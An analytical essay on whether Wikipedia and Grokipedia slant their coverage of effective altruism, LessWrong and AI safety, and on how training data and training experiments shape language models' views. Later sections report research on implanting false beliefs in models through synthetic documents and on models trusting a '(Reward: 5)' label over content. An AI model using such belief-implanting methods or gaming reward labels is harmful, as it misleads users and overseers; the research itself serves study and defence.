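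Rozado considers the objection that conservatives may themselves express more negative emotion, which Wikipedia would merely report. Rozado replies that other studies dispute this, and that the model was told to judge how the text treated the person, not what the person said. The reply is reasonable, but the objection is rather weak. A stronger objection is that the people in the sample did different things. The House of Representatives impeached Donald Trump twice and never impeached Barack Obama, so Trump's name will appear in more negative paragraphs even if editors write neutrally. Rozado's comparison works only if left-leaning and right-leaning figures have equally creditable records on average, which the report does not independently measure.

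The choice of gpt-3.5-turbo as the scorer is also a problem. Rozado suspects that OpenAI's models have absorbed Wikipedia's slant, partly because word associations in the two are mildly to moderately correlated. If so, the scorer may have rated conservatives lower because it had absorbed the same slant Rozado was trying to measure. Rozado tested the scorer on easy cases such as Nelson Mandela and Joseph Goebbels, which would not reveal such a slant.

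Wikipedia usually answers charges of slant, as a spokesperson did in 2021, by saying that articles tend to become more neutral as more people edit them. Greenstein and Zhu's results partly support this, but mainly for articles with thousands of revisions.

Researchers can deal with the problem of differing records by controlling the facts. In an experiment reported in 2015, researchers added positive and negative statements, all with reliable sources, to the Wikipedia biographies of US senators. Other editors removed the negative statements more often and faster than the positive ones. They did this for serving senators of both parties, but not for senators who had recently retired or died. The bias was towards people in office, so researchers would not have found it by comparing left with right.

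The same reasoning applies to effective altruism. An article that reports Sam Bankman-Fried's conviction will get a low sentiment score, but omitting the conviction would make the article worse. Because a low score can result from accurate reporting of bad events, a critic would need a benchmark to show slant, such as another encyclopedia's account of the same events or the amount of space Wikipedia gives to a comparable scandal in a comparable movement.

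Wikipedia's co-founder Larry Sanger argues in *How Wikipedia Smears Conservatives* that asserting a controversial view in an article is not neutral, even if the view is objectively true. Jimmy Wales, the other co-founder, made a similar objection in November 2025 to Wikipedia's article "Gaza genocide", which stated as fact that Israel was committing genocide. *A Wikipedia Of Alternative Facts?* (Wilmot, 2026) reports that Wales wanted the article to say that various governments and legal bodies had made or rejected that charge. Editors who had spent a lot of time weighing the evidence were angry, and one told Wales to "show your homework". By Sanger's standard, an encyclopedia that said in its own voice that "effective altruism is a cult" would be slanted even if the claim were true. An editor who thinks neutrality means following the weight of evidence would first want to know whether it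 was true. Anyone who reports a slant score has already chosen one of these standards, because measuring wording can't decide between them.

### Grokipedia's sources, errors and stalled edits

Elon Musk intended Grokipedia to counter what he saw as Wikipedia's left-wing bias. It launched with 885,279 articles by xAI's model Grok, many of them barely altered from Wikipedia. Triedman and Mantzarlis (2025), in *What did Elon change?*, downloaded almost all of them within three days and found that 56% carried a notice saying the content was adapted from Wikipedia. Only about 7% of the articles on subjects that Wikipedia's editors list as controversial carried the notice, so Grok evidently departed from Wikipedia more on those subjects.

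Grokipedia also cited sites that Wikipedia's editors rate "generally unreliable" more often than Wikipedia did (5.4% of citations, against 2.9%). A larger share of its citations went to social networks and other sites where users write the content. It also cited more than 1,000 conversations with Grok. One claim about the Belgian politician Guy Verhofstadt came from a chat in which a user had asked Grok to find damaging information about him, and Grok had described the results as "some solid, some speculative". Citing these chats is close to circular sourcing, because Grok also writes Grokipedia's articles.

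Wikipedia's own editors made the ratings, which favours Wikipedia, though independent reliability scores gave a similar picture. Triedman also works part-time for a Wikimedia company. For these movements, looser sourcing could slant articles either way, because an encyclopedia without Wikipedia's rules could draw freely on both LessWrong and RationalWiki.

The evidence on accuracy is vivid but narrow. The journalist Bill Adair, who founded the fact-checking site PolitiFact, checked Grokipedia's article about himself and found 32 errors in about 5,600 words. Wikipedia's 700-word article had none. Adair (2026), in *Elon Musk’s Grokipedia is littered with mistakes*, counts only seven of the 32 as details that Grok seemed to have made up. Another Grokipedia article merged his life with that of a baseball manager of the same name. Adair is well placed to judge these articles, but they are about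 one man, and he also thinks Grok found useful material that Wikipedia lacks.

Readers can suggest corrections, but Grokipedia did not act on them for much of 2026. Renée DiResta and Ronald Robertson examined 225,496 suggested edits on 34,519 pages for Lawfare and found none that Grokipedia had accepted or rejected in the previous three months. Techdirt's *Grokipedia stories* reprints their main findings from August. Grokipedia's edit log was also unreliable. After an apparent mass rewrite on March 14, it listed some accepted edits as rejected, even though the changes seemed to be in the articles. According to Adair, updating resumed in late September. Studying edit histories, as TracingWoodgrains did on Wikipedia, would therefore be much harder on Grokipedia.

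### Does Grokipedia favour a party?

The most detailed study of Grokipedia's slant, *Grokipedia stretches the US political spectrum* (Koch and Posztos, November 2026), compared Grokipedia's and Wikipedia's biographies of American politicians, 1,162 of them in February and 1,614 in November. For each sentence, a language model trained to classify political text estimated the probability that its author supports conservatives and the probability that its author supports liberals. A biography's "lean" is the average of the first probability minus the average of the second, and the "shift" is Grokipedia's lean minus Wikipedia's.

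A few words can sharply change the classifier's estimate. Wikipedia's article on Mike DeWine, the Republican governor of Ohio, reports that he signed a bill restricting abortion. Grokipedia's version adds that he is "a longstanding pro-life advocate". From the first passage to the second, the estimated probability that the author supports conservatives rises from almost zero to almost one. Over DeWine's whole biography, the lean rises only from 0.056 to 0.182, which is typical for a Republican.

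| February 2026 | 572 Republicans | 590 Democrats |
|---|---|---|
| Biographies that shift to the right | 89% | 53% |
| Change in probability that the author supports conservatives | +0.129 | +0.044 |
| Change in probability that the author supports liberals | +0.002 | +0.043 |
| Average shift (positive means right) | +0.126 | +0.001 |

This looks like favouritism towards Republicans, but Koch and Posztos found that ideology accounts for it better. For 1,022 politicians they had a left–right score calculated from votes in Congress, which is independent of anything either encyclopedia says. In both encyclopedias, the more conservative the politician, the more conservative the author seems. But the slope is 0.437 on Grokipedia and 0.210 on Wikipedia, or about twice as steep. The pattern holds within each party, and also in the third of pairs whose lengths are most similar, so it isn't just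 a result of Grokipedia's greater length. On average, the shift in November was

shift = 0.067 + 0.227 × ideology,

where ideology is negative for liberals and positive for conservatives. A politician at 0.5 shifts right by about 0.18 and one at −0.6 shifts left by about 0.07. Grokipedia thus stretches the spectrum, as the paper's title has it. The formula also contains a plain push to the right, however. The shift is zero at about −0.3, well to the left of the centre, and a politician exactly in the middle still moves right by 0.067. "Stretching" is a good description of the slope, but it plays down that offset.

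Koch and Posztos also checked whether Musk's political interests mattered. The 27 Republicans in races where his America PAC had spent at least $100,000 shifted by 0.172, compared with 0.156 for 31 Republicans in similarly contested races without its money. A difference that small could easily be chance. The test rules out a large extra shift for Musk's candidates, but not a modest one.

Koch and Posztos suggest that Grok may write about each politician in the voice of that politician's supporters. The phrase "pro-life" fits this idea, since opponents of abortion use it to describe themselves. But Koch and Posztos concede that their classifier cannot distinguish taking a side from describing a position. An article that says more about a conservative's conservative positions will sound more conservative even if it is fair.

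Another study gives less support to the idea that Grok describes its subjects as their supporters would. In *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia*, Vlahos, Bied and De Bie (2026) had four language models rate 1,394 pairs of articles about government ministers around the world, from strongly biased against the subject to strongly biased in favour. The models rated 39% of Grokipedia's articles as biased and 29.7% of Wikipedia's. All four, including Grok, rated Grokipedia less neutral on average, though Grok found the smallest difference. Grokipedia's articles were more favourable to politicians from economically right-wing parties and harsher on those from parties that support gay rights, while Wikipedia's were more favourable to the latter group. If Grok described everyone as their supporters would, its articles on socially liberal politicians should have been favourable too.

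The studies may not conflict, because they measured different things. Koch and Posztos measured which side the author seems to be on, in one country, and placed politicians mostly by their individual voting records. Vlahos and colleagues measured favourable treatment across many countries and gave each minister the party's position. No human checked the four models' ratings, which differed a good deal on what counts as neutral. Claude rated 25% of the articles neutral and DeepSeek 86.9%. The safest conclusion, which both studies support, is that a politician's ideology affects the article more on Grokipedia than on Wikipedia.

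### From politicians to movements

None of these studies reports separate results for articles on effective altruism, LessWrong or AI safety, so what follows about those articles is inference. Krebs and her colleagues' result applies best to them, because it concerns how a wiki recruits its writers. There is no obvious reason why like-minded volunteers who are one-sided about abortion would treat LessWrong more fairly.

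Measures of left–right slant work poorly for these movements. Émile Torres attacks them from the left, while Marc Andreessen dismisses fears about AI because he wants the technology to advance faster. A classifier that looks for support for liberals or conservatives could miss that both men criticize these movements. Researchers could build a new list of phrases that distinguish the camps, such as "AI safety advocates" and "AI doomers", but they would need a large body of text from each camp, and the camps overlap.

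Sentiment scoring would be the easiest method to apply to intellectual movements because it doesn't rely on political parties. It would still require other movements for comparison and enough mentions to average over. A classifier whose score can swing from zero to one on a single phrase may be acceptable for a study of 1,614 biographies, but it is too unreliable for a study of one article about LessWrong. For so few articles, careful human readers who don't know which encyclopedia they are reading would probably do better than any automatic method.

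The figures for Wikipedia's political articles probably understate the slant in its articles on small intellectual movements. The articles Greenstein and Zhu studied had hundreds of contributors each, whereas Gerard was for years the most frequent editor of the article on LessWrong. The figures don't show whether small communities might find it easier to agree on neutral wording, but the long dispute over neoreaction gives little reason to think so.

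For Grokipedia, even the direction of slant is hard to predict. If Grok writes in the voice of a subject's supporters, its article on effective altruism should be more favourable than Wikipedia's. But Triedman and Mantzarlis noticed that its articles on Keir Starmer and the congresswoman Pramila Jayapal gave more prominence to alleged controversies than Wikipedia's did. If that pattern extends to movements, Bankman-Fried's fraud would feature more heavily. Both politicians are left of centre, however, so the pattern may reflect their politics rather than how Grokipedia treats subjects in general.

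## Training-data studies: how much each kind of source contributes

Outsiders can seldom check whether the slanted text was in the training data, which is the second condition for inheritance. Gizmodo reported in 2023 that OpenAI had disclosed nothing about GPT-4's training data, citing the "competitive landscape". Models that anyone can download are often no better documented. Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues note in *The FineWeb Datasets* that the training data of Llama 3 and Mixtral is not public. The programmer Simon Willison recounts that in 2026 the news site 404 Media traced one large order of rare books to an Amazon AI training facility, but only because the bookseller agreed to put a tracking tag in the shipment.

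Some developers publish their model's tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens. Software builds a tokenizer by repeatedly merging the most frequent pair of neighbouring pieces in a sample of text, so the order of the merges depends on what the sample contains. *Data Mixture Inference* (2024) uses that order to estimate how much of the sample was Wikipedia, web crawl, books, scientific papers or code. The method is much too coarse to pick out LessWrong, and a developer can train the model on different text from the sample used to build its tokenizer.

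### What open collections contain

Anything more specific has to come from open corpora, the collections of training text that anyone can search. The Washington Post (2023) worked with the Allen Institute for AI to publish the best-known analysis of one, C4. Google made C4 by filtering a single web crawl from April 2019, and it was used in training Google's T5 and Facebook's LLaMA. Google's patent site contributed the most tokens, followed by Wikipedia. Five of the top ten sites were news outlets, led by the *New York Times* in fourth place. More than half a million personal blogs together supplied 3.8% of the text that the Post could categorize.

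The Post's article doesn't discuss RationalWiki, LessWrong or the Effective Altruism Forum, though its search tool let readers look up any site. No published study appears to compare the three sites' shares of a training corpus. Willison looked up his own blog, which had 189,767 tokens and ranked 106,649th of about 15 million sites, so even a site that small was in the top 1%. LessWrong and RationalWiki are both far larger and probably ranked much higher, unless the crawler missed most of their pages. The 2019 crawl predates FTX's collapse and the TESCREAL label.

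The sizes of the sites are easier to establish. *lesswrong 260509*, a crawl of the forum from May 2026, contains 45,933 posts averaging 1,324 words and 906,338 comments averaging 106 words. That is about 157 million words, most of them in comments. The contributor Harley-ml counted 1.8 tokens per word in a smaller collection of posts. At that rate, all of LessWrong comes to roughly 280 million tokens. The *Dataset Card* from Marin, a project that builds language models in the open, lists 8.6 billion tokens for Wikipedia, about 30 times as many.

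*eaforum 260506*, an incomplete crawl of the Effective Altruism Forum, contains 8,913 posts, or about 14 million words excluding comments. Even if RationalWiki's roughly 8,000 articles averaged 2,000 words each, the whole wiki would be only a tenth the size of LessWrong, and few of its articles concern these movements. Measured by volume alone, insiders' text greatly outweighs RationalWiki's.

### What changes a source's influence

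A source's share of the web is a poor guide to its influence on a model, because developers don't train on the web as they find it. Wikipedia made up only 0.2% of the pages in Common Crawl's December 2025 crawl, partly because the crawler avoids overloading popular sites. But most developers also download Wikipedia separately, and Wikimedia Enterprise, the encyclopedia's commercial arm, says it is in nearly every open training corpus. *SlimPajama-DC* (2023) describes six training mixtures. Wikipedia supplied between 2% and 4.5% of the tokens in five of them, and the sixth had no separate Wikipedia component. Shares of tokens aren't strictly comparable with shares of pages, but these figures suggest that developers often gave Wikipedia at least ten times the weight a crawl would.

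Repetition adds to this. In the *SlimPajama-DC* experiments, the model trained on the Common Crawl text once but on Wikipedia more than once. In such a setup, a model trains on a sentence from Wikipedia's LessWrong article several times for each time it trains on a LessWrong post.

Quality filters also favour some sources, and their criteria have changed. For GPT-2, OpenAI collected pages linked in Reddit posts with a score of at least three, according to OpenWebText2's *WebText Background*. Selecting for popularity could admit both a widely shared attack on effective altruism and an equally popular defence, but miss a dull explanatory page that nobody posted. Newer filters are based on the text itself. Penedo and colleagues started with 15 trillion tokens of web text and kept 1.3 trillion, or about 9%, after filtering for educational value. Such a filter would probably score an encyclopedia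 article higher than a forum argument full of private jargon.

Christopher Chou's *Top scoring URLs using MEDU by MMLU Subset* counts the pages that a filter scored as most useful for exam questions in different subjects. For the humanities, the *Guardian* came first with 288,374 pages, followed by Wikipedia, the *Atlantic*, the *New York Times* and Slate. Slate made Roko's basilisk famous, and the *Times* published the disputed article about Scott Alexander. LessWrong's absence from the top of the list means little, because the lowest figure shown for the humanities, 50,751 pages, is more than LessWrong's total number of posts. The counts are suggestive, but only the proportion of each site's pages that passed would show which sites the filter favours.

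Cruder filters may reduce how much a hostile wiki such as RationalWiki contributes to training data. Google removed pages from C4 using a list of 402 English words, mostly obscenities. Such a list is more likely to remove a satirical RationalWiki page that contains swearing than a polite encyclopedia article that makes the same accusation.

Copies on other sites raise a source's influence if they survive deduplication. Gokaslan and Cohen (2019), in *OpenWebText Corpus*, broke each document into overlapping runs of five tokens and removed documents whose similarity to another was above 0.5. The usual measure of similarity is

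similarity = runs found in both documents ÷ distinct runs found in either.

Suppose a wiki article has 1,000 such runs, and a mirror site reprints it in full alongside 1,200 runs of other material. The similarity is 1,000 ÷ 2,200, or about 0.45, so deduplication keeps both pages. It can also keep an old version of an article if editors have since rewritten enough of it. A developer who deduplicates each crawl separately will also keep one copy from every crawl that captured the page.

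Mirror sites also favor insiders by giving their posts additional addresses. Every LessWrong post in the 2026 crawl has a second address on GreaterWrong, a mirror of the forum. Many Effective Altruism Forum posts are also on a second host, whose name begins with "forum-bots" and which is apparently intended for automated visitors.

Sites can also withdraw their text. *The Common Pile v0.1* (2025), which describes a corpus of only openly licensed and public-domain text, notes that the number of sites blocking AI crawlers has risen sharply since mid-2023. If newspapers block crawlers more often than forums do, newer corpora will contain relatively more self-description and less journalism. Developers can offset this by buying licences from publishers.

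### A worked example

These factors can be multiplied together to give a rough measure of how much of a source the model meets in training:

exposure = tokens × surviving copies × passes × share kept by filters.

The table compares a small set of wiki pages about a movement with the movement's own forum. All the figures are invented.

| | Wiki pages | Forum |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens | 0.1 million | 50 million |
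| Surviving copies | 10 | 1 |
| Passes | 3 | 1 |
| Share kept by filters | 1.0 | 0.4 |
| Exposure | 3 million | 20 million |

The forum starts with 500 times as much text as the wiki but ends with less than seven times the exposure, and most forum posts are about other things. If every wiki page describes the movement, over 15% of the forum's surviving text must also describe it for the forum to give the model more description than the wiki. If 1% does, the forum supplies 0.2 million tokens of description, a fifteenth of the wiki's contribution.

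RationalWiki would need mirrors and repeated training passes to reach figures this favourable. Wikipedia is more likely to reach them because developers add it to the training data separately and often repeat it. The formula also assumes that every token has the same effect, and only training experiments can establish how exposure changes a model's answers.

### What researchers found about political text

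The most thorough measurement of slant in training data concerns national politics. In *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025) randomly sampled the training data of three open models, excluding code and mathematics. Two language models classified each sampled document as left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral, and one of them broke ties.

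| Training text | Used for | Left-leaning | Right-leaning | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dolma 3 | OLMo 3, pretraining | 3.84% | 2.17% | 1.77 |
| Dolmino 3 | OLMo 3, late pretraining | 3.06% | 1.85% | 1.66 |
| RefinedWeb | Falcon 2, pretraining | 3.13% | 1.38% | 2.27 |
| The Pile | Pythia, pretraining | 4.46% | 1.75% | 2.55 |
| SFT mix | OLMo 3, learning from example answers | 2.27% | 0.36% | 6.28 |
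| DPO mix | OLMo 3, learning which answers people prefer | 1.88% | 0.42% | 4.46 |

Political text was a small part of every dataset, averaging 5.4% of pretraining documents and 2.46% of post-training documents, but it was more lopsided in post-training. The true imbalance may be larger than the table shows, because on a test set of news articles the classifier identified 59% of left-leaning articles but 75% of right-leaning ones. A separate count, based on the known leanings of news outlets, also found more left-leaning than right-leaning material in the three pretraining datasets it covered.

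Ceron and colleagues then compared the data with the models' opinions. They gave each model 239 statements, such as one proposing free childcare, from European voting-advice websites. Each statement had 72 versions, and each version was given 30 times. The statements covered eight policy issues. For each issue, the researchers calculated the stance of the training text as (S − O)/(S + O), where S is the number of documents in support and O the number opposed. The models' stances correlated strongly with those of the training text, at 0.88 on average. Pythia, which gave many invalid answers, was the only model whose correlation (0.66) was not statistically significant. OLMo 3's correlation was already about 0.91 after pretraining and rose to 0.96 after the first stage of post-training.

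Each of those correlations rests on eight points, one per issue, and Ceron and colleagues stress that they don't establish a cause. The four pretraining datasets also agreed with one another almost perfectly (0.96 on average), so each model would probably match another model's training data nearly as well as its own. The study therefore had little variation to test whether different data would have produced different opinions. It does suggest that the usual ways developers filter web text barely change the text's broad political direction.

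None of these figures is about effective altruism, LessWrong or AI safety, and a surplus of left-leaning text doesn't imply hostility to them. Random sampling would also work badly for such small subjects. If one document in 100,000 mentioned effective altruism, the largest sample, with 473,837 documents, would contain about five mentioning it. A 2025 study by Xu and others, cited by Ceron and colleagues, used a method better suited to these movements. They searched training data for terms connected with 32 US Supreme Court cases, and also found a strong correlation between the views in those documents and the models' views.

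### Who defines the movements?

A search of that kind could test whether models learn these movements' ideas from the forums but their definitions mainly from wikis and the press. This could happen because insiders, who write most of the text connected with the movements, may seldom define their community for outsiders. "Fringe" and "cult" could then be prominent in a model's answers even though sympathetic text far outweighed hostile text in its training data.

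The hypothesis is plausible for LessWrong, whose regular readers don't need the site explained. Only 213 of its posts, or 0.5%, carry the label for posts about the forum itself, although authors probably forget to use it. The hypothesis is less convincing for effective altruism, which recruits and whose organizations publish introductions for newcomers. Ozy Brennan complained about such introductory articles in 2017.

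Outsiders' definitions of a movement may also come from its members. Wikipedia's account of LessWrong's purpose begins with "LessWrong describes itself as". Harley-ml's collection of posts, published for training language models, introduces LessWrong as "dedicated to improving human reasoning and decision-making", which is very close to the forum's own wording. A researcher who counted only where definitions appeared would credit these to Wikipedia and a dataset, and miss that the movement had written them.

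### Testing the hypothesis

The first step is to count each site's pages. Common Crawl indexes the addresses it captured, and *Common Crawl × Hugging Face Storage Buckets* explains how to query by site the April 2026 crawl, which has over two billion pages. *Practical Datasets for Analyzing LLM Corpora Derived from Common Crawl* (Hagar and Bandy, 2025) provides site counts for 96 crawls and lists of the addresses included in the corpora C4, RefinedWeb and CulturaX. Comparing these lists with the matching crawls would show what share of RationalWiki's and LessWrong's pages remained after filtering, so at least one factor in the exposure formula could be measured instead of assumed.

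Next, researchers would have to separate pages that define a movement from those that only mention it. *Organize the Web* offers small classifiers that sort pages by topic and format, and a 200-billion-token corpus already labelled this way. Researchers could use the labels to narrow the search to news reports or encyclopedia-style articles, for example. People would still need to read a sample and mark which pages define or judge the movement, and whose words those pages use.

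Tracing tools start from the model's answer instead. Liu, Blanton and colleagues (2025), in *OLMoTrace*, introduced one for the OLMo models, whose training text is public. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) sets out how it works:

1. It splits the answer into tokens.
2. From the start of each word, it finds the longest run of tokens that also appears, exactly, in the training text.
3. It adjusts the ends of each run so that they don't cut a word in two.
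4. It discards any run that lies inside a longer one.

The search is fast because the tool keeps a suffix array, a list of every position in the training text, sorted alphabetically by the text that follows. The tool can find a phrase by repeatedly halving the list, much as a person looks up a word in a dictionary. For a trillion tokens, this takes about 40 steps. In one example, the model's biography of Celine Dion included the words "Her career took off when she won the 1988", which the tool found word for word in the training text.

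To test the hypothesis on one movement, a researcher could ask OLMo many times what effective altruism is, trace the distinctive phrases in its answers, and record who wrote the matching pages. If the hypothesis is right, those phrases should come disproportionately from wikis and journalists, even after adjusting for how much text each group contributed. The hypothesis would be wrong for effective altruism if most of the phrases came from the movement's own introductions.

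Paraphrase is a serious obstacle. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested OLMoTrace on computer code whose variables had been renamed. The tool did well on snippets of seven tokens but poorly on those longer than 15, because each new name broke the match into short pieces that many documents shared. A model that rewrites RationalWiki's accusation in its own polite words would defeat the tool in the same way. Common phrases cause the opposite problem, since "critics have compared the community to a cult" might match dozens of pages even if none of them led to the answer.

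Attribution methods try to find that reason. *TRAK* (2023) scores training examples by their estimated effect on the model's output, whatever their wording. One of its tests used facts that a language model got right only after further training on a set of abstracts, and checked whether the method could identify the abstracts that expressed each fact. That is closer to the evidence needed to show inheritance, but a set of abstracts is tiny compared with a pretraining corpus, and the test was designed so that each fact appeared in the new training text. A characterization such as "cultish" may have built up from hundreds of pages, none of which mattered much alone.

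## Training experiments: does slanted text change what a model says?

Training experiments test the third condition for inheritance, that the text changed the model's answers. Most of the experiments described here used political news or invented facts, and none used hostile or friendly pages about effective altruism, LessWrong or the AI safety movement.

### Partisan news and forums

Feng, Park and colleagues (2023) ran an influential early experiment in *From Pretraining Data to Language Models to Downstream Tasks*. They continued pretraining two small models, RoBERTa and GPT-2, separately on each of six collections of text: left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning news, and posts from left-leaning, right-leaning and non-political sections of Reddit. They first removed text that looked hateful so that they could test the effect of ordinary partisan writing.

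They scored the models with the political compass test, an online questionnaire of 62 statements. It places the respondent between −10 and 10 on a social scale (liberal to conservative) and an economic scale (left-wing to right-wing). RoBERTa fills in missing words, so they had it complete "I ___ with this statement" and compared the probabilities of words such as "agree" and "oppose". GPT-2 wrote a reply, which a separate program classified as agreement or disagreement.

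Left-leaning text generally moved the scores left, and right-leaning text moved them right. Left-leaning Reddit posts took RoBERTa's social score from 2.97 to −3.03, but most shifts were much smaller. On average, Reddit text moved RoBERTa's social score by 1.60 and its economic score by 0.61, while news moved them by 0.64 and 0.90. More partisan text and more passes through it did not push the model to either extreme.

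The slant also affected misinformation detection, a task that doesn't ask for an opinion. When Feng and colleagues trained the RoBERTa versions for this task, the left-leaning ones were stricter with right-leaning outlets and more lenient with left-leaning ones, and the right-leaning versions did the reverse. A model might therefore describe effective altruism politely and still apply uneven standards when a user asks whether an accusation against the movement is true.

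The political compass is a crude measure, as Feng and colleagues acknowledge, and agreeing with a statement about company profits is very different from describing a community. Neither model had gone through post-training.

### News scripted by a government

*State media control influences large language models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, 2026) later found a large effect in a bigger model, with better controls. The researchers used Llama 2 13B, whose original training data contained very little Chinese. They continued its pretraining on up to 64,000 documents of one of three kinds: government-scripted Chinese news articles, unscripted articles from state-controlled media on similar topics, or ordinary Chinese web pages. Every version then received the same post-training, in English.

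The researchers asked each version 144 questions about Chinese politics. They used GPT-4o to judge whether each answer was more favourable to China's government than the answer from a Llama 2 without the extra Chinese text. If the extra text had no effect, the retrained model would give the more favourable answer 50% of the time. After training on only 6,400 scripted articles, it did so almost 80% of the time when the questions were in Chinese. The other two kinds of text also raised the rate, but by less. When asked whether China is an autocracy, the original model and the one trained on web pages answered that it is, while the one trained on scripted news answered that China is a democracy.

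This experiment is much more informative than Feng and colleagues' study because it included unscripted articles. These covered similar events to the scripted articles, so the extra effect of the scripted ones probably came from how the government wanted those events described.

But the design favoured a large effect. The Chinese articles came last in the model's training, and later text tends to have more influence than earlier text. Waight and colleagues also expect an institution to have the most influence when it produces a lot of text, phrases its key ideas consistently, and writes in a language that is scarce in the training data and used mostly in one country. Critics of LessWrong may reuse phrases, but they write in English, where they compete with many other writers. The 80% figure is therefore a poor guide to how much RationalWiki could influence a model.

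### When sources contradict each other

Both experiments gave the model concentrated training on one kind of text, whereas a web corpus contains RationalWiki, LessWrong and the *New York Times*, which disagree. The pretraining loss favours the most frequent continuation in a given context, but frequency isn't the only influence. *Formality is Favored* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2024) tested whether writing style matters when two sources give different facts equally often.

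1. They invented 1,000 people and gave each a birth date, birthplace, university, field of study and employer. The people did not exist, so the model could have learned nothing about them before.
2. They made up a second, conflicting set of details for each person.
3. They put the first set into biographies in one style and the second into biographies in another, with five wordings of each. In one example, a newspaper-style text has Olivia Hamilton born in Nanjing in 2012. A novel-style text begins "Once upon a time" and has her born in Paris in 1803.
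4. They trained Llama 2 7B on all the biographies together, for five passes.
5. They compared the probabilities the model gave to two short, plain sentences, one for each version of a fact.

The preference for style A over style B is then

Pr(A, B) = pairs in which the sentence from A is more probable ÷ all pairs,

and 50% means no preference.

| Style A | Style B | Preference for A |
|---|---|---|
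| Newspaper | Novel | 63.9% |
| Scientific report | Novel | 61.8% |
| Newspaper | Social media | 60.7% |
| Correct spelling | Poor spelling | 59.5% |
| Scientific report | Social media | 59.1% |
| Newspaper | Scientific report | 50.3% |

The model still favored newspaper style over novel style when the test sentences sounded like a novel, so it was not simply matching the style of the question. Three other models, two of them Chinese, showed preferences in the same direction. Within the Pythia family, the preference for newspapers grew with model size.

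Li and colleagues suspected that models favour formal text because it usually agrees with the rest of the training data. To test this, they attributed biographies to made-up newspapers from two groups. For some of the people, they added neutral biographies that backed one group's version more often than the other's. The model then favoured the better-supported group even on people with no supporting text. The same method could undo the preference for formal text. When the novel's version had nine supporting biographies for every one supporting the newspaper's, the model came to favour novels.

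A preference of 60 to 40 would give an encyclopedia article only a modest advantage over a satirical wiki page or a casual forum post. The experiment with supporting texts is more worrying, because it suggests how circular sourcing could affect a model. Every supporting biography reworded a single invented record, so none was independent confirmation, yet the source they agreed with still gained influence. Retellings of the nervous-breakdown story about Roko's basilisk could also strengthen that story and make the model more likely to accept other claims from the same source. However, Li and colleagues tested only simple facts, such as birthplaces, and only in training added after pretraining, so it is unknown whether a label like "cultish" would spread in the same way.

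### Learned cues of reliability

The experiment with invented newspapers suggests that a model can learn which sources to rely on without being told. Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2023), in *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, isolated this effect by giving famous people random aliases. The training data contained questions and answers about each alias, and separate definitions, such as one saying that "xyz" meant Cleopatra. Each definition started with one of two meaningless strings. Definitions with the first string always matched the answers, and those with the second never did.

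The researchers then trained the model on definitions of new aliases, without any questions. The model later answered questions about these aliases better if their definitions carried the reliable string, although nothing in the second round of training rewarded it for treating the strings differently. The effect was small, became noticeable only in models with at least a billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts), and grew with model size. However, when the researchers asked directly whom an alias referred to, the model did better on definitions with a completely new string than on those with the reliable one. They could not explain this result.

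A large model could in principle learn in this way that Wikipedia's statements predict other text better than RationalWiki's do. But a source can agree with other text and still be wrong, and Krasheninnikov and colleagues warn that a widespread conspiracy theory or misunderstanding could make the sources that repeat it look reliable too.

### Labels as a remedy

Developers can help models tell sources apart by putting a label before each document. Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, mixed invented biographies with junk text that supplied seven of every eight training tokens. Models that saw each useful fact 100 times stored about a twentieth as much useful knowledge as they did without the junk. When a special token preceded every useful document, they stored about half as much as without the junk, though nobody had told them what the token meant. As Krasheninnikov and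 colleagues point out, however, "useful" referred to how often documents about the same subject recurred, so a false article copied on ten other sites could count as useful.

In *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025) tested labels on real web pages. For the first 90% of training, they put the site's name, such as en.wikipedia.org, before each page. They left the names out for the last 10% so that the finished model would work without them. A model with 1.6 billion parameters trained this way on 160 billion tokens matched the average test score of an ordinary model trained on 240 billion.

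Users could also steer the model with the names. It got 60.9% of a set of common-sense questions right when the address of Fact Monster, a trivia site, came before them, but 53.6% after the address of 4chan, a forum notorious for offensive posts. It produced less toxic text when Wikipedia's address came first.

In terms of probability, ordinary pretraining teaches a blend of all sources,

p(x) = Σ_c p(c) · p(x | c),

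where x is a piece of text and c its source. With labels, the model can learn each p(x | c) separately, so it can tell how RationalWiki would continue "LessWrong is" from how LessWrong would. That would help a model to attribute a judgment instead of asserting it. But most users ask their questions without naming a source, and the model then has to fall back on some blend. Labels don't determine what that blend should be. Developers would have to settle it in post-training, which Gao and colleagues did not study.

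*The SMeL Test* (2025), a benchmark of media literacy, described models with source labels as small proofs of concept. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026) has since described a far more capable model whose developers labelled its pretraining text by type, language, domain and source. *Beyond URLs* (2025) found that only fine-grained labels sped up training, which suggests that "wiki" would be a poor label, since it could mean either Wikipedia or RationalWiki.

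Labels that grade quality carry their own risk, because a model may learn to trust the label over the content. Jia and Wu (2026), in *Correct Labels Are Not Enough*, trained models on multiple-choice questions in which the note "(Reward: 5)" always marked the correct option. When they moved the note to a wrong option, the models chose that option on 97–100% of questions in a common-sense test. The problem did not show up in tests without the note, where the models still answered most questions correctly. A developer who marked every Wikipedia article "reliable" might similarly teach a model to accept Wikipedia's mistakes. A label that names the source without grading it seems safer, although a model can still learn to rely too heavily on the name.

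### Implanting beliefs with synthetic documents

Since 2025, researchers have trained models on false claims to see how far the models come to use them as they use real knowledge. For each of 24 false claims, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, had a language model write 40,000 documents, including news articles and textbook passages, that all assumed the claim was true. They mixed each set with 40,000 ordinary web pages and trained Llama 3.3 70B, an already post-trained assistant, on the result.

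One implanted claim was that people usually bake cakes at 450°F instead of 350°F. The retrained model repeated this claim and applied it, for example when writing software for a smart oven. It usually kept to implanted claims even when the researchers warned it that its training had included something false, or when another model argued against those claims over four turns. Training on varied documents implanted claims more effectively than training on paraphrases of one description. Implausible claims that contradicted basic knowledge, such as a new law of gravity, were much more fragile.

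A characterization such as "LessWrong is a fringe community" doesn't contradict basic knowledge, so it should be among the easier claims to implant. But 40,000 documents that all agree on one point are an extreme case, since real hostile pages are far fewer and friendly pages contradict them.

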